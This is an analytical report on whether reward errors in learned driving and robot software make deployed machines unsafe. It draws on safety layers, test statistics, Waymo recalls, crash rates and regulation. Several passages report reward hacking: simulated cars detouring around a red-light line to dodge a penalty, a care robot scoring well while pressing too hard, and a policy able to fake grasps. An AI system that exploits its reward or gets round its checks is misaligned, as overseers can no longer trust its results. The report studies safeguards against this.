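*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to confirm that cars obeying the rules for travel in the same lane don't collide. The proof assumes values for the braking strengths and the response time, which designers still have to choose well. If they expect the leading car to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows to 45 metres. Designers now set the acceptable risk through these numbers instead of the reward, which at least lets other people inspect their judgement.

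RSS also assigns responsibility. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that RSS guarantees zero accidents only if every car follows the rules. If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes, the following car may crash without being at fault.

### Fences, distances and forces in factories

Factories relied on external limits long before robots learned from rewards. ISO 10218-2 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), a standard for industrial robot installations, covers these limits. The simplest is a fence or other guard that keeps people out while the robot moves. A sensor can also trigger a protective stop when someone enters.

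*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps people and robots apart in a shared space without a fence. The robot slows as a person comes closer and stops if the distance falls below a minimum. As a simplified example, suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that is moving at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop the arm. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3. With 0.1 metres added for measurement error, the arm must begin to stop when the person is 1.2 metres away.

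*Power and force limiting* allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact gentle enough not to injure them. The standard sets limits for both brief impacts and contact that traps part of the body. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because even a weak arm is dangerous if it holds a sharp blade, so only a whole application can be validated as safe for shared work.

None of these protections depends on how the software chooses its motions. A simulated care robot in the BIRD tests pressed on a patient with over 3 kilonewtons of force and still scored well. On a real machine, a working force limit would have stopped that motion even if no one had corrected the reward.

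The protections must themselves be reliable. According to the sensor maker SICK, in *More safety for humans and machines*, the revised rules require engineers to set a reliability level for each safety function, such as the emergency stop or speed monitoring, based on the risk.

But these limits prevent only certain kinds of harm. A force that is harmless to a hand can bend the pins of a circuit board, and a fence doesn't protect the parts inside it. The limits also don't stop a robot from faking a grasp if it has learned to do so, because it can fake one without exceeding them.

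### Where external limits fail

A safety layer can act only on what the machine detects. If a car's sensors miss a stationary lorry, the minimum-gap rule cannot keep the car away from it. Detection is easier in a factory, where a light curtain only has to register that something has broken a beam.

The layer's model of the machine may also be wrong. In the earlier RSS example, suppose worn brakes let the following car slow at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. If it keeps the required gap of 40.4 metres and the leading car makes an emergency stop, the following car hits it at 10.5 metres a second (38 km/h). The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this car because it assumes braking of at least 4 metres per second squared.

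Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran into this problem with a small drone. Their safety layer predicts the drone's motion and allows for a certain amount of error. The largest error on the real drone was about six times as large as in their simulation. They treated the largest errors as outliers and allowed for less than half the maximum. This kept the layer from becoming too restrictive but left those errors outside its guarantee.

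A safety limit can have the same loophole as a reward. The Tartu cars drove around a painted line to avoid the penalty for running a red light. If the designers had instead made touching the line a constraint violation, or used a shield to prevent it, the same detour would have satisfied either limit.

Many safety layers stop the machine as a fallback, but stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over, and an arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps them trapped. The safety report from the robotaxi company Waymo (2020) therefore treats reaching a safe stop as a separate function, which can require the car to keep driving for a while after something goes wrong.

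Oh and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. One safety layer simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the attempt succeeded. The robot committed no violations with this layer in five training runs on each of two tasks. The layer's guarantee depends on a stopped robot being safe, which was true because nothing else in the room moved. A second layer used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of simulating the stop. The robot committed some violations with this layer, but fewer than with either method that had no safety layer.

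### Training with the limit in place

A policy trained without the safety layer may trigger it constantly. If a path just beyond the limit earns more reward, the policy steers towards it, the layer corrects it, and the machine jerks back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*.

In theory, the learner can still find the best safe policy when it trains with the layer in place. Oh and colleagues prove this for an ideal layer, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. The layer leaves the best safe policy unchanged, and no unsafe policy can outperform that policy because the layer blocks its unsafe actions. The proof assumes that the learner eventually finds the best policy and that an ideal layer exists.

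Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight extending slightly beyond its position limits. Some policies were trained with the layer in place. They started each attempt from a safe state and lost reward in proportion to the layer's corrections. The table gives average returns out of a possible 250.

| Training | Return with the layer | Return without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
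|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No layer, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Layer, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Layer, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Layer, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding the safety layer to an already trained policy lowered its return by about 10%. At best, training with the layer recovered about 63% of this loss, while a simple penalty for breaking the limits recovered about 46%. The layer's clearer benefit was that it almost eliminated violations during training, which matters most for robots that learn on real hardware.

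The real drone gave similar results over five flights per method. The average return, out of 375, was 263.5 for the policy trained without a layer or penalty, 311.7 with a penalty alone and 316.1 with the layer and a correction weight of 1.

The third column of the table shows that two of the policies trained with the layer could hardly fly without it, presumably because they had learned to rely on its corrections. A weight of 10 preserved the return, but every policy still broke the limits once the team removed the layer. If a layer might fail or switch off in use, engineers need to know how the policy behaves without it.

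*CBF-RL* (2025) deliberately removes the safety layer after training, which saves computing time. Its humanoid robot trained with a barrier function and extra rewards for safe behaviour, then climbed stairs without the layer. The paper reports that the robot still behaved safely. But without the layer, safety depends on the policy again, and nothing would block a bad step on an unfamiliar staircase.

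Wu and colleagues kept the safety layer on during both training and use. Two robot dogs played a game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tried to reach the other's end first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The team first trained the safety layer against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy behind that layer. Their method had higher win rates in simulation than eight other safe-learning methods, including constrained ones. This suggests that a safety layer need not make a robot too cautious, which matters in factories, where slow work is usually a disadvantage too. However, unsafe play also lost the game, so the rules already favoured safe robots.

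### Checks around learned driving software

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and that a separate layer in the car verifies the paths the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

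It is unclear how independent the layer is. The 2026 post describes it as AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. If some of its judgements are learned, they could contain reward errors too. According to the 2025 post, the main model also produces signals for checking its paths, along with the objects and road layout that make such checks possible. If that model failed to detect a pedestrian, both the planned path and the check could be wrong, unless the layer also detects objects by another method. Neither post describes such a method or gives the share of paths the layer rejects.

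Waymo also presents the check as an advantage over rivals that use a single network from sensors to steering. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the engineering point is reasonable, because a separate program can check a planned path against a list of nearby objects much more easily than it can check a steering command alone.

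Mobileye published the gap rule in RSS, so outsiders can put their own numbers into it, dispute its braking assumptions or try to prove it wrong. They can't do that with Waymo's layer. But the published rule doesn't show how well a particular car measures the gap or how often its software has to enforce the rule.

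## Whether reward errors make deployed machines unsafe

A faulty reward can't hurt anyone while the policy stays in a simulator. For a reward error to cause an injury in a factory or on a road, five things have to be true:

1. Training on a reward shapes what the deployed machine does.
2. The reward departs from the intended objective.
3. Training finds the gap between the two and enlarges it.
4. Tests before release miss the resulting behaviour.
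5. Safeguards on the running machine fail to stop it.

Doubt about any of these five claims weakens the conclusion. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. Most of the evidence on rewards and training comes from policies trained for research, and most of the evidence on tests and safeguards comes from machines in daily use.

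### From the reward to the finished machine

Companies train some deployed machines using rewards. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in simulation for part of its driving model's training, and Physical Intelligence's robots practised folding boxes at the site where they worked. It is much less clear how much the reward determines a machine's behaviour. A robotaxi's behaviour may also depend on recordings of human drivers, detailed maps, written rules and a layer that checks each path, and no company has published how much each contributes. Many industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed and use no reward, so the argument about reward errors does not apply to them.

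When a company does use a reward, that reward almost certainly departs from the objective at least slightly. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. All nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check scored driving above staying parked, even at crash rates people would reject. But those rewards came from research papers, and a company that is held responsible for its crashes has a stronger reason to weight them correctly. Some errors are harmless, such as a penalty that makes a car leave a cyclist more room than necessary.

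Policies trained in simulation have exploited gaps in their rewards. The cars in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* drove around a red line through the oncoming lane, even though the red-light penalty was set to its maximum for the tests. In a study by Pan and colleagues, larger traffic policies blocked a slip road, but four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm as the policies grew. Tying a policy to recorded human driving also leaves it less room to exploit a mistake. Only the developers of machines on sale could establish whether their policies learned to exploit a serious gap in the reward.

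### A hundred successes in a row

Tests before release have to catch whatever training got wrong, and a short run of successes says little about rare failures. Suppose a robot policy succeeds in all 100 of its test trials, as HIL-SERL's policies did on each task. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To be 95% confident, engineers look for the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

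(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true failure rate may therefore still be about 3%. Running day and night with one cycle every 30 seconds, the arm would complete 2,880 cycles a day and, at that rate, fail in about 86 of them.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. An arm that takes 30 seconds per trial completes 2,880 trials a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once a day, engineers need about 3 × 2,880 = 8,640 successes in a row, which takes three days. A factory can easily run such a test if a failure only means a jammed connector.

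The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble working conditions. Three days of insertions with one batch of connectors are weak evidence of how the robot will handle a later batch with stiffer pins. A policy that exploits a success classifier can pass any number of trials if engineers use the same classifier to count successes.

### Why road testing takes so long

Deaths on the road are so rare that the same method demands enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock worked through the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the death rate per mile and n is the number of miles driven without a death, the calculation is

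(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, with R = 1.09 / 100,000,000

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died during those miles, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, even though that death rate would be a third of the human rate.

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of covering 200 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Companies also keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that it drives the same way.

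Tests would probably catch a reward error, because developers don't rely on random miles alone. In simulation they can send a car through the same roadworks thousands of times with small variations. A policy that gains by exploiting its reward should do so whenever it can, so a loophole in ordinary traffic should show up quickly. The Tartu team found its loophole by watching recordings. Tests are more likely to miss a loophole that depends on an unusual situation, or on the interaction of two parts of the software that behave well separately.

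### A fault that appeared after release

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a faulty change can get through testing. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and children get on or off. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for failing to stay stopped, and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

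The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, the feature caused this problem only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

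Waymo rolled the release out broadly across its fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring of cars in service picked up the first known case, which Waymo traced to 22 September. It installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The fault led to 12 known citations but no collisions. Testing the old feature or the new prediction method alone could have missed the fault, because it arose from the combination of the two.

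Waymo's update may not have fixed the school bus violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 after finding that most of the violations had occurred since Waymo finished the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

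This is good evidence that testing can miss dangerous behaviour, possibly even the same behaviour twice, but it isn't evidence that a reward caused the behaviour.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

The case against the last premise, that safeguards fail, rests mainly on Waymo's crash record. The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in four cities and had 64 such crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200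 crashes.

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

Companies report many minor incidents that most people would ignore, so the researchers had to decide which crashes to count. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but left out one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Across all the companies, only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged met their standard. Reporting differences probably make Waymo look worse, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies risk penalties if they omit one.

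Other figures are much less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California up to 19 November 2026. This count can't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous or just more numerous, because it doesn't account for how many miles each company drove. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

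A crash rate measures the whole system, so a car with a flawed reward could still have a low rate if a checking layer corrects its mistakes. The IIHS result therefore puts an upper limit on the harm reward errors could have done in Waymo's ordinary driving up to 2024, but it doesn't show that the rewards were right.

Crash rates don't capture every kind of harm. An opinion article in Streetsblog points out that they leave out cars that block an ambulance or pass a school bus without hitting anyone. The comparison also ends before the school-bus problem began.

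### Emergency scenes and closed freeways

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent every developer of driverless cars a letter about emergency scenes. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that driverless cars had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He rejected the idea that these are rare "edge cases" and called developers to meetings by the end of the month. Morrison didn't name a company or a software fault, so the letter supports the claim that safeguards are failing but doesn't show why.

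Waymo's problems on freeways are better documented. The company described the spring incidents to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) cover the events of November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) covers the recalls that followed.

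| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
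| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic |

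The June update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that entered a construction zone. Neither the update nor the path-checking layer stopped three cars from driving into a closure in November.

Waymo and California responded quickly once they knew about the incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after those in May, and California acted within a week of those in November. Waymo says that the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. But the recall for directed traffic followed a collision, in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. When Waymo filed the recalls, it had finished the update for directed traffic, on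 6 November, but was still working on the update for closed lanes.

Safeguards can cause problems themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that more than 60 stationary Waymo cars had to be moved after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and that some had blocked first responders. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) reports that a TechCrunch investigation found dozens of injuries among test drivers at Waymo and Amazon's Zoox in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

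### Rewards and rival explanations

No public evidence links any of these incidents to a training reward. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones describe what the cars did and what the company changed, but they don't mention rewards or training. The field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form is blank in all three reports.

Other kinds of error could explain the same behaviour. In a perception error, the software misreads what the sensors detect. In a mapping error, the car's map is wrong or out of date. In a rule-coding error, an engineer writes an instruction that gives the wrong result in some situation. In a prediction error, the car wrongly predicts what another road user will do.

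Two earlier recalls fit these explanations. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) mentions a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024, after the software wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move, and another of more than 670 after a car hit a utility pole that May. Waymo said at the time that its software had given the pole too low a damage score and that the map lacked a hard road edge in the alley. The table lists the three later recalls.

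| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's account | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicle, 2024 | Had two minor collisions | Mispredicted its movement | Prediction |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Hit the pole | Low damage score, missing road edge | Perception, mapping, a badly chosen score |
| School buses, 2025 | Drove on too early | Concluded that they were in the way of a priority vehicle | Prediction, a coded rule, a reward |
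| Flooded roads, 2026 | Slowed without stopping | Detected possibly impassable water | Misjudged depth, a coded rule, a reward |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Drove in at speed | Gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Perception, mapping, a coded rule, a reward |

The construction-zone account sounds most like a reward error. If a reward deducted 30 points for passing too close to debris and only 5 for entering a closed lane, a policy trained on it would learn to swerve between the cones to avoid the debris. But an engineer could also write the same bad priority by hand into a rulebook's rankings. And a car that didn't recognise the closure would drive into it whatever its priorities were. Waymo's wording doesn't make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the zone, misjudged its importance, or did both.

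In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says an empty car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at a lower speed. By this account, the car didn't simply fail to see the water. A reward that gave too much weight to progress could produce this behaviour, and so could a rule to slow down for water of unknown depth. As an interim measure, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood. This helps whatever the cause, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

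The clearest perception failure involved another company, Zoox. According to Engadget, it recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026, after one drove into an active emergency scene, because they failed to identify smoke. A better reward would not have helped, because the car couldn't recognise the smoke.

NHTSA (2026) is still investigating the most serious recent case, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. A reward can influence how a car balances progress against risk, including how slowly it drives past a school at drop-off time. But a speed rule, a late detection, or the child appearing too suddenly for any driver to stop could also explain the collision.

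When a trained policy chose the path, Waymo could check whether a reward error explains the choice by comparing the returns for entering the closed lane and for staying out of it. Outsiders can't make this comparison without access to the reward function.

### Accidents with industrial robots

People have died in accidents with industrial robots since long before robots learned from rewards. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. In most of them, a stationary robot struck a worker while operating under its own power, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. A robot that repeats a fixed program can kill this way if someone enters its reach while it still has power.

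Perception can also fail. In 2023 a robot in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it at a vegetable-packing plant, reportedly because it failed to distinguish him from a box. A procedure that cut the robot's power before anyone came within reach would have prevented the death, whatever the robot detected.

No public evidence links an industrial robot accident to a training reward. This is only weak reassurance, because few factory robots have learned from rewards, and investigators who find a missing safety guard may have no reason to ask how the software chose its motions. Still, a reward error in a robot that works behind a fence is much more likely to damage parts than to hurt people. The risk to people grows when robots work without a fence, as care robots and mobile robots must.

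### What approval rules ask about learned behaviour

ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, concentrates on safeguards such as fences, stops and force limits rather than on how the software chooses the robot's motions. It doesn't require anyone to disclose or test the reward used to train that software.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stop a robot arm could fall under this rule. A learned policy that inserts connectors behind a conventional light curtain would not, because the curtain performs the safety function. It is less clear how the rule applies to a policy that stops learning before the machine goes on sale, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

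The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and to let people correct them at any time. These requirements would limit some effects of a bad reward. For certain autonomous machines, the manufacturer must describe in its technical file how it developed, tested and validated the system. A thorough manufacturer might include the reward, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require it.

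US federal law does not require driving software to pass an approval test before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. Streetsblog reports that in July 2026 the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) also requests comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would allow commercial use. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles their cars drive.

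California does require a permit, and under its revised rules a company has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially, according to the state announcement in Sierra Daily News. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This condition applies to how the cars behave, regardless of what caused the incidents.

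Many countries outside the United States follow UN vehicle regulations. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems that relies on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. Assessors would also audit the company's safety management and test the vehicle, and the company would have to monitor its cars in use. An assessor could ask about the reward during the audit, but the draft doesn't require a separate test of it.

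Regulators have a sensible reason to focus on behaviour instead of rewards. A test of whether a car stops for a child at a crossing can reveal errors in perception, maps, rules and rewards. Regulators would also learn little from a published reward alone, since Gigaflow's nine terms produced both careful drivers and drivers that ran red lights. Companies would probably also object to revealing a valuable part of their design.

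Behavioural tests cover only the situations somebody thinks to test, and examining the reward can help testers find others. A regulator could do this without the full formula by describing 50 pairs of outcomes, such as waiting behind a closed lane versus driving through the cones, and asking the company which outcome in each pair its reward scores higher. Knox and colleagues found faults in seven of nine published rewards with a single comparison of this kind. The answers would reveal bad priorities before a car acted on them, although they could not show whether the car would recognise the cones.
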